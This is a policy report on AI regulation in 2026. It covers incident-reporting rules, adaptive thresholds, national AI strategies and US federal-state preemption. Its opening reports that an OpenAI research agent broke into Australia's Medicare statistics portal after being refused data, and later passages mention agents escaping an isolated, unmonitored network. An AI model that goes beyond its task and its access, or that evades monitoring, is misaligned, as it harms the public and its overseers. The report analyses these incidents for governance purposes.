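On 18 June 2026, US time, the agent was researching medical spending and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that it then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent found a way to make the server follow instructions sent through the public interface without a password. It read internal files and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

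| Stage | Time taken | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 55 days | A duty to monitor agents |
| From that record to OpenAI's email of 10 September | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A staffed office that receives reports |

A 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, to 27 August, and the EU code's five-day deadline would have brought it forward to 17 August. Neither would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. That is a long delay if attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, as Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, says in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce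 mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand the facts first. He accepted that this was wrong and that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI now promises to notify victims immediately and give them regular updates, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

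The case also shows that a company's leaders may not know what its staff know. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and didn't mention Medicare. Kwon said this was because Altman hadn't yet heard about it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and Kwon acknowledged that OpenAI had been making up its own standard as it went along.

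Australia hasn't yet made AI incident reporting compulsory. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November, but the one on reporting is only to "consider" compulsory reports with deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The wording covers "misaligned behaviour", so an agent that broke its instructions could be reportable even if it hurt nobody. This is sensible, because the Medicare break-in revealed a great deal despite causing little damage.

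The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such incidents. HeadTopics reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A company would have a reason to keep quiet if its report could lead to its own prosecution, so a parliamentary committee wants to limit how regulators use reports. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators couldn't rely on compulsory reports of possible unauthorised activity to impose penalties, but could still penalise a company on evidence they found themselves. This seems a fair compromise if failing to report is itself an offence. Otherwise a company could stay silent and hope nobody else noticed, which might well have worked in the Medicare case.

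### What aviation and vaccines can teach

Other industries have dealt for decades with the fear that reporting a problem will lead to punishment. NASA collects confidential aviation safety reports on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots don't have to report their own mistakes to the agency that licenses them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that reporting works best when regulators and companies both want to fix the problem, or when a safe harbour protects those who report.

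Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow set of harms, since broad criteria in other fields have buried useful reports in trivial ones. California's SB 53 began with narrow criteria, and most of the year's important incidents fell outside them or were borderline. They would answer that regulators should review the criteria often and widen them, as California is now preparing to do. Their suggestion to consider exempting developers from compulsory reports if they test enough before release is less persuasive, because reports are most useful for the faults that testing missed.

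Handling reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reporting in the United States would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be much greater.

Even a well-run reporting system receives only some incidents. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. With foundation models, a report may also have to pass through several organisations. Suppose the assistant makes 200 serious errors. If the hospital notices half of them and tells the firm about half of those, and the firm tells the developer about half of what it hears, the developer learns of 25.

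The number of reports also means little without the number of uses. If one assistant draws 30 reports in 3 million answers and another draws 10 in 200,000, the second has five times as many reports per answer. A regulator would need usage figures to see this, and few reporting rules require them. Usage figures would also make comparisons fairer to large companies, whose products attract more complaints because more people use them.

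An incident report can't prove what caused the harm, because some patients on warfarin bleed without taking ibuprofen. Reports are good for spotting patterns that deserve a proper study. To make such a study possible, a report about the assistant should include the conversation, the version of the model, and any changes the firm had made to it.

### Watching products in use

Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that governments should connect information about which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. The developer has some of the information about products, the firm has some about use, and the hospital has most about harm. Without these connections, a health ministry that learned of the ibuprofen error couldn't find the other hospitals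 whose assistants used the same model.

Hospitals have already shown the value of checking a product on their own patients. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a study of software that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software came from Epic, a company that sells electronic patient records. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, considerably worse than Epic had reported. The software was a narrow system, not a foundation model, but hospitals have more reason to check a general model that changes with each update.

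Monitoring can also find benefits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on an assistant built on an OpenAI model, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI. The clinics also had to coach clinicians to act on the assistant's warnings. Tests of the model alone would not have shown these results or the need for coaching.

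More simply, a hospital can have a pharmacist check 300 randomly chosen answers each month. This would almost certainly reveal an error that affects 2% of answers, but an error that affects one answer in 10,000 would probably be found only if several hundred hospitals pooled their checks.

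## How rules can keep up with changing technology

If monitoring shows that a rule no longer fits the products it covers, someone needs the power to change it, and needs to use that power before companies and their customers have adapted to the old rule.

David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. The "evidence dilemma" covers half of this problem, the lack of knowledge. The other half is that people organise their work around a technology. If a government had barred chatbots from answering medical questions in 2021, hardly anyone would have noticed. The same rule today would disrupt hospitals, insurers and thousands of software firms, and all of them would lobby against it. Collingridge advised governments to rely less on prediction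 and to prefer decisions they can easily correct.

### Who can change a rule, and when

| Device | Example | Who holds the power | What prompts a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the statute, detail in a code | EU AI Act and its code of practice | The AI Office, with the experts who draft the code | New standards or experience |
| Power to update a threshold | AI Act, Article 51 | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Technical progress |
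| Regular review | California's SB 53 | State legislature, on a department's advice | The calendar |
| Sunset clause | Parts of the USA PATRIOT Act | Legislature, which must vote to keep the rule | The calendar |
| Capability trigger | Risk levels in developers' safety frameworks | Whoever runs the test | A test result |
| Approved change plan | US rules for medical software | Regulator, in advance | The maker's own update |
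| Approval that lapses | Aviation rules for software tools | The applicant, who must show that the approval still holds | A change in the tool or its surroundings |
| Limit that tightens with growth | Banks' capital buffers | National supervisor | Fast growth in lending |

Britain has used codes in this way since the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Parliament wrote a broad duty to keep workers safe, and the regulator issues codes that explain how to do so in particular trades. A company that ignores a code can still defend itself by proving that it met the duty another way. The AI Act's code of practice has a similar role, and the AI Office can have it revised without reopening the Act. Because companies know most about current practice and help to shape the text, a code may keep up with industry practice but not with the risks.

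Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or add other indicators, when better algorithms or chips make it outdated. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission has so far not changed the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its value, which Article 51 only partly allows.

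California's yearly review is weaker, because only the legislature can adopt the new definitions that the Department of Technology recommends. An ordinary bill passed in 2027, after the first recommendations, would take effect on 1 January 2028, so even a routine, unopposed correction takes about a year. An urgent bill can take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

### What reviews and expiry dates have done elsewhere

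The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality limits every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged until 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter after an environmental group had sued over the missed reviews. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen examined about thirty American health, safety and environmental programmes and reported in 2010 that only a handful included plans for their own revision.

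A duty to review therefore needs an enforceable deadline and a cycle that suits the technology. In May 2026, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a new AI law and another law that makes state agencies review their rules every five years, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Five years may suit most of what a state regulates, but an AI rule written in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, would only now be reaching its first review.

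A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule ends unless they vote to keep it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states copied it within five years. When Richard Kearney surveyed them in 1990, around a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviewing agencies took up a lot of legislators' time, and most agencies survived.

An expiry date can force legislators to revisit a law, but it doesn't ensure reform, as the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 shows. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing another, which the government was secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Because the power was due to expire in June 2015, Congress had to vote, and it ended the bulk collection. The deadline led to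 reform only after a leak gave legislators new information. The power lapsed for good in 2020, after both chambers had voted for some form of renewal but couldn't agree on a text.

The American legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that temporary laws suit uncertain problems, because legislators can decide again when they know more. The tax lawyer Rebecca Kysar is more sceptical, pointing out that lobbyists return with offers of campaign money each time a tax break is due to expire. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

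These cases suggest that any AI rule with an expiry date should also require a study, finished before legislators vote on renewing the rule. A disclosure law might last four years, with an independent evaluation due in the third. The dates matter less for a safety rule that would leave the public exposed if it lapsed through deadlock. Legislators could keep such a rule in force unchanged until they vote, and still require the evaluation.

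### Rules that respond to events

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes "if-then" triggers. If a specified ability or pattern of misuse appears, tighter access controls, an outside review or a suspension begins automatically. Two legislators who disagree about when AI will be able to run a cyberattack alone can both vote for a rule that has little effect until then. Developers' safety frameworks already work like this. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions because it had rated the model "critical". But a company can easily rewrite its own triggers, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its promise to pause. A trigger in law would be harder to rewrite, though the law would also have to make developers test for the abilities that set it off.

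The US Food and Drug Administration uses a different approach for medical software that changes after approval. The manufacturer submits a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any other change requires one.

For the hospital assistant that answers patients' questions, a plan might allow monthly updates as long as the assistant gets no more than ten of 1,000 test questions about drug combinations wrong. Letting it recommend doses would be a new use and need a new review. The firm would struggle to follow the plan if the developer of the underlying model changed it without telling the firm. The FDA has rarely had to deal with this so far. Rost counts more than 1,250 authorised devices that use AI or machine learning,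 as of early 2025, and notes that none used generative AI. Most are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still check.

When an approved software tool or its working environment changes, aviation puts the burden of proof on the company. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft. A tool keeps its approval if nothing has changed, but after a change the approval lapses unless the company shows otherwise. If only the working environment has changed, the company must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the company must work out which parts of the approval still hold and redo the rest.

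If OpenAI had needed an approval of this kind for its cybersecurity tests in 2026, valid only while the agents stayed on an isolated network under live monitoring, the approval would have been void from the start because the monitoring wasn't running. After the alarm on 27 June, staff would also have had to prove that the network was still isolated before continuing. Zietsman wants AI companies to attach such conditions to the documents that govern their agents. He has an interest in the idea, since he promotes his own scoring system for these documents. He accepts that aviation's methods assume software that behaves the same way every time. Proving that an updated AI model is "equivalent" would be much harder, because a model rarely gives exactly the same answers twice.

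Banking has a rule that tightens when growth speeds up. After the 2008 crisis, international standards introduced a capital buffer that supervisors can raise during a lending boom. The standards include a guide that compares total credit, as a share of the economy, with its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero until credit is 2 percentage points above trend, then rises steadily to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Supervisors can depart from the guide if they explain why.

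*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies this to AI that companies use internally. Officials would track an index of how fast the leading laboratories' capabilities are growing. They would order more testing, more audits or slower deployment when progress sped up, and relax the requirements when it slowed. Each model would add to the index its training computation multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach into other systems.

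July's break-in at Hugging Face exposed a problem with the formula, which is that a model's score can jump if its agents escape. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy factor of 0.9 and a reach of 0.01 because it sits on an isolated network, scores 9 × 10²³. If its agents escape and its reach rises to 0.5, the score becomes 4.5 × 10²⁵, fifty times higher, though the model hasn't changed. Mehta anticipates this with a minimum reach for very capable models and a new score whenever reach changes. But OpenAI didn't know that its agents' reach had changed, so the minimum would have to be high enough to treat escape as a real possibility.

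Mehta acknowledges other limits. Nobody can audit a laboratory's capability the way an accountant audits a balance sheet, companies may race or hide progress to avoid a tighter limit, and no central bank can rescue the public if the safeguards fail. The proposal is also untested. Its simplest part needs no new formula. When new models arrive unusually fast, a regulator could ask for outside reports every three months instead of every six. But regulators may not use their discretion. The US Federal Reserve adopted its version of the bank buffer in 2016 and kept it at zero through 2025.

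### One rule from 2023, written three ways

Suppose a legislature passed a law in 2023 that required developers to test a model's ability to break into computers before releasing it, and to report the results. The legislature could have defined the law's coverage by computation (any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations), by capability (any model that can write working code to exploit a known software flaw), or by company (any developer that spent over $1 billion on AI research in the past year).

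| Later change | By computation | By capability | By company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length | Misses small models that improve by running longer | Covered if testers allow enough time | Covered |
| Agents that act | The count ignores what tools a model has | Misses skills other than writing code | Covered, but the test is out of date |
| Use inside the company | No duty before release | No duty before release | No duty before release |
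| Repair needed | A different measure | New tests, and a broader list of skills | New tests and an earlier starting point |

A regulator with the power to update the compute threshold could have lowered it when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 appeared, but the threshold still wouldn't have accounted for what these models gain from running longer. A threshold based on capability does better, though it depends heavily on the test. If a model solves 5% of hacking tasks in a minute and 40% in an hour, whether a 20% limit covers it depends on how long testers let it work.

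Agents are harder to cover with the capability-based rule. An agent can steal a password, use it to reach a second machine, and continue from there without writing any exploit code. If the statute used the wording "able to gain access to a protected computer" and let officials choose the tests, they could replace the test in months, whereas a statute that described the 2023 test itself would need an amendment. The company-based rule would cover the developer throughout, but the developer's staff would be running tests designed for chatbots.

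None of the three versions covers internal use, because the duty starts at release. Changing the threshold would not have brought the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in under the rules. Powers to update rules usually cover numbers and technical criteria but not wording such as "before release", so the moment a duty begins is the part of a statute that needs the most careful drafting. A better version would have required each covered company to test its most capable model every three months, and again before connecting any model to systems outside the company's control. Cheap models from small developers would still need a separate low threshold.

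### Three changes and their causes

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had a good mechanism for updating its rules. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and revise them regularly. The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

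Politics caused that change. The Republican platform had promised the repeal during the campaign, and nobody seems to have evaluated what the reports had achieved. Mehta concludes that a system built on one executive order is fragile. New knowledge did change policy later. After Anthropic's Mythos showed what a model could do with software flaws, Trump signed an order inviting government tests before release. The older reporting scheme would have given officials an earlier start.

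The EU's Digital Omnibus, the July amendment to the AI Act, delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) stresses that the amendment did not change the duties on foundation models. Under the Commission's original proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council chose to make those the fixed start dates instead. Companies can plan better with a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in a year.

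*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislature's stated reasons, which include "experience gathered from the implementation" of the Act. That reason is partly fair, because companies would have had to comply without finished standards to follow. But that experience concerned the standards, not whether high-risk systems had become safer. Politics also mattered. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The same amendment responded to a newer harm by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI tools for making sexual images of children, or of people without their consent.

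Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and health care never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 after they failed to agree on amendments. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes what happened next. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that suspended enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it.

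The lawsuit and the deadline explain the timing, but the content partly reflects what people had learned. *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that small businesses, schools and hospitals complained they could face penalties for bias in a system somebody else had built. Two years of negotiation with them and with consumer groups produced a framework before xAI sued. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". EPIC, a privacy group, describes the outcome in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) as the repeal of significant parts of the original law. The duties to assess and manage discrimination never applied, so nobody can say whether they would have reduced it.

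The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell the organisations that use their decision tools about any update, including a change to model parameters or default settings, that is likely to affect the tools' results for the intended use. This is useful because a hospital, for example, would then know when to repeat its own checks. The law's timetable is poor, however. The attorney general's detailed rules are due by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start, so companies may have no time to read them before they have to comply.

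### What flexibility costs

Any power to tighten a rule can also be used to loosen it. The Omnibus took about eight months to go from proposal to law, through a public process with votes. A regulator that could raise a compute threshold tenfold might exempt most developers in three months. Large developers have the staff to follow the consultation, but few people outside the industry would. One safeguard is to let officials tighten a limit themselves but require a legislative vote to relax it. However, a threshold that only ever tightens would soon cover models that nobody considers dangerous. Mehta argues that rules which visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and evidence for a change in either direction seems a better compromise.

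Companies also spend money preparing for rules that never bind them. A Colorado employer that spent $100,000 preparing the assessments in the 2024 law, which it expected to need by February 2026, has lost much of that money, while a competitor that did nothing has lost none. If this happens often, companies learn to wait. Developers can plan for triggers written in advance more easily than for open discretion, because they can see which test result will lead to which duty. For other changes, a fixed notice period, perhaps six months with an exception for emergencies, would protect companies that prepare early.

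Courts limit how much power a legislature can delegate to regulators. Under EU treaty law, the Commission can change only the "non-essential elements" of a statute. Lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations probably qualifies, but replacing a rule about models with one about companies almost certainly doesn't. The European Parliament can block a change by objecting, but the US Congress could not have the same power, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can override an official's decision only by passing a law. American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, and they also require clear authorisation for rules of great economic importance. If Congress wants regulators to update a definition in a federal AI law, it therefore has to grant that power explicitly and provide a principle to guide its use. The Supreme Court applied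 the guiding-principle requirement fairly generously in 2025, when it upheld the fees that fund rural telephone and internet services.

Capability triggers have a legal advantage. As early as 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a law that took effect when the president found a stated fact. If Congress named the dangerous ability itself and left officials to determine whether a model has it, the law would be easier to defend in court than one that let officials decide which abilities are dangerous. But Congress would have to pass a new law for every dangerous ability it had failed to name.

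## What one country can do alone

A legislature can only write rules for companies within its reach. The United States and China host nearly all the leading developers, so their governments can inspect laboratories, restrict training or cut off users abroad, as the US did with Anthropic's models in June. Most other countries import the models they use. The EU is in between, because it hosts few leading developers but most leading developers want to sell there.

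Countries that import AI models face the same dangers as those that develop them. The Straits Times article *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Countries with no AI developers had to respond as quickly as those with them.

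### Tools for hosts and importers

| Tool | Country that hosts leading developers | Country that imports their models |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on training and internal use | Can inspect a developer and stop its work | Little power |
| Conditions for selling | Strong | Depends on the size of the market |
| Public purchasing | Strong, as a big early customer | Stronger if public bodies buy together |
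| Testing institute | Can require access by law | Needs the developer's consent, except for open-weight models |
| Computing power for researchers | Chips available at home, at least in the US | Other countries' export rules can interrupt supply |
| Sector regulators | Full authority over users | The same |
| Help for firms that adopt AI | Full control | The same |

An importing country's conditions on sales work only if its market is worth more to a developer than the conditions cost. A developer that makes $100 million a year in profit from one country will probably comply with a reporting rule that costs $5 million, but would leave rather than accept a rule that delayed its worldwide launches at a cost of $500 million. An importing country can therefore benefit from asking for documents that developers already write for the EU or California. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread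 of EU rules through global companies the "Brussels effect".

A country acting alone can sometimes get a developer to change its service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to get around the block also rose, so a ban can disrupt work and still be evaded.

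Public buyers can also gain bargaining power by purchasing together. A supplier can ignore one hospital with a €200,000 contract, but 50 hospitals buying together have €10 million to spend and can insist on test results and notice of every model update.

Computing power is harder to secure alone. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company is headquartered in the US. A Brazilian university may therefore need US approval to build its own cluster.

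In *The UK foundation models opportunity*, a briefing from the UK government's AI Council, Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about dependence and a technology gap that would become harder to close. They listed seven things a national capability should do, including testing models before deployment, making the public sector an early customer and working with allies. They thought a government could own some technology, get access to some through companies and share the rest with partners. They put the cost of training GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, at $5 million to $12 million then. Owning a frontier model now costs far more, so testing and purchasing are more realistic for most countries.

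### Five national strategies

| Country | Main goals | Money | Legal force | How it measures progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Security, home-grown technology, wider use | Over £700 million in the autumn 2026 package | No statute on developers | Reports on the 50 recommendations in a 2025 plan |
| South Korea | A place among the world's top three AI powers | About 10 trillion won in the 2026 budget | AI Basic Act, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) after a grace period | A new plan every three years, as the law requires |
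| Japan | To be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI | Seeks about 1 trillion yen in private research investment | A 2025 act without penalties | Targets for public use of AI, eventually 80% |
| India | Cheap computing power, Indian models, skills | 103.7 billion rupees over five years from 2024 | Guidelines and existing law | Mostly counts inputs, such as subsidised processors |
| Brazil | A leading supercomputer, models in Portuguese, better public services | 23 billion reais for 2024–2028 | A plan that binds no company; the Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024 | Budgets and targets for each programme |

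National AI budgets cover different things, so their totals are hard to compare, but South Korea's is about $135 per person for one year and India's is about 16 cents per person per year. India put 44% of its budget into computing power and about 0.2% into its "Safe and Trusted AI" programme. Brazil set aside about 0.4% of its budget for regulation and governance.

Britain, by contrast, is putting more than £415 million into security, about 60% of the package. That figure comes from *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, a trade association that had lobbied for some of the money. Much of this is for general cyber defence. The rest includes £60 million for a fund that backs British AI companies and £80 million for buying research from them. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely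 on technology built overseas". But according to techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits and access for the new biosecurity programme, more than the £165 million the government is putting in. Britain will get a lot of research for its money, but it will depend on two companies whose models it also tests.

Countries that spend more don't necessarily have stronger laws either. South Korea's maximum fine would be trivial for a large developer, but its law requires big foreign providers to appoint a local representative. That gives officials someone to contact, which Australia might have found useful during the Medicare case. Japan's act relies on cooperation and lets the government publish what it learns from investigations. That may work for companies that care about their reputation in Japan, but the act has no penalty for those that don't.

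### What evaluations have found

Auditors have mostly found that governments track their spending better than its effects. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors examined the EU's AI plans, which date from 2018, and found that the European Commission had increased its own research spending on AI but had no adequate system for monitoring the results. The EU's investment targets were vague and out of date, and the member states had not agreed how much each would contribute. The gap between American and European venture capital investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

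Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023. Only 37% were using AI, usually for one or two purposes, and 70% named a lack of skills as a barrier. A strategy judged by its number of announcements could miss this problem, because buying software for a ministry that can't use it would still look like progress.

Xavier describes the OECD.AI Index, which compares countries on both government policies and results in areas such as research, infrastructure and governance. The OECD cautions that comparable data are scarce and that policies change quickly. A health minister could learn from such an index that a country has an AI strategy, but not whether patients are safer. A better evaluation would track a few outcomes from the start, such as medication errors in hospitals with and without AI assistants.

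### The price of a competent authority

| Authority | Money | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | About 140 planned at its creation in 2024 | Can demand documents, order changes and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff, by its own account | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
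| US testing centre (CAISI, since renamed) | About $10 million a year | Enough money for perhaps 40 people at $250,000 each | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls the UK institute the best-funded agency of its kind. By the column's figures, and at $1.30 to the pound, the institute's yearly budget is more than eight times that of the American centre. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have raised the American centre's budget tenfold.

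The EU AI Office has the strongest powers, but only some of its staff examine models, because others promote research and adoption. Britain's institute has more testers but no power to make a developer fix a serious flaw it finds.

A smaller country can afford a modest oversight programme. Suppose it tests ten models a year and each test takes six people eight weeks. That is 480 person-weeks, or about 11 full-time staff. Ten more could read incident reports, inspect deployers and give legal advice. At $200,000 each, including overheads, the 21 staff would cost $4.2 million a year, and computing might add $2 million. Recruiting staff is likely to be harder than finding the money, because AI companies often pay several times a civil servant's salary. Secondments from universities and an agreement with a larger institute to train new staff would help.

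### Washington and the states

Countries with federal systems must also decide which level of government acts. In the US, a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, because state law gives way only to a valid federal law or the Constitution, usually after a court ruling. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 therefore works indirectly. According to CSIS, it set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. That funding included part of a $42.5 billion broadband expansion programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

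The order has had limited success. By June the effort had stalled in the courts, Broadband Breakfast reported, and Mondaq (2026) found that it had not displaced the states' approach. State legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills this year. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. The Justice Department has had more effect by joining companies' lawsuits. It backed xAI against Colorado, then supported the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), from the left-leaning outlet Raw Story. The litigation task force has since become part of a larger one that also pursues criminals and foreign states.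 The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the new body will coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits on AI, so it could still sue states.

Congress could override state laws directly, but it has repeatedly declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

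In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act together, proposed a draft Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States would have kept their general laws and their authority over models from deployment onwards. In return, the largest developers would have had to undergo audits every six months. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would instead override only weaker state laws.

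| State law | Order 14365 | June draft | Reworked FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: developers report most critical incidents within 15 days | Stands unless a court blocks it | Replaced by a federal 15-day rule | Overridden, if the bill keeps its 72-hour deadline |
| New York, from 2027: report within 72 hours | Stands unless a court blocks it | Replaced by the federal 15-day rule | Stands |
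| Illinois: AI may not replace licensed therapists | Stands unless a court blocks it | Stands, because it concerns use | Probably stands, because it concerns use |

The June draft would thus have given New York slower warnings than its own law requires. It would also have overridden California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Tech Times. Industry groups backed the draft. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said it would not accept any attempt to "tie the hands of states", as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to require safety testing and incident reporting without overriding any state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

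There is a good case for national rules on developers. A model that escapes from a California laboratory can damage a company in Ohio, where voters have no say over California's law. Uniform rules also save companies from preparing several reports on the same incident. But the complaint that state laws form a patchwork applies mostly to laws on chatbots, hiring and health care, which the June draft would have left in place. The three states' frontier laws already share their thresholds and cover only a few very large companies, so replacing them with national rules would save a small start-up little.

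CSIS values the states as places to test rules, because Congress can use the results. States can also act while Congress is deadlocked, though the federal warning on cigarette packets made this harder by overriding tougher state rules. A federal minimum would leave states free to go further, so it looks like the better choice for rules on frontier developers. Its weakness is that people can disagree about which law is more "stringent". If a state required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents with deaths, lawyers could argue over whether its law was stricter or weaker than a 72-hour federal rule that covered every break-in. Congress could avoid much of this by having the laws compared one duty at a time and letting a company send the same report to both governments.

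Passing such a bill will still be difficult. Senate Democrats will have 56 seats in January, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, and the president can veto any bill that reaches him.

### Whether strict rules drive developers away

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can move its headquarters or training, or withhold a product. Moving could help it escape rules on laboratories, but not rules on what it sells in the country.

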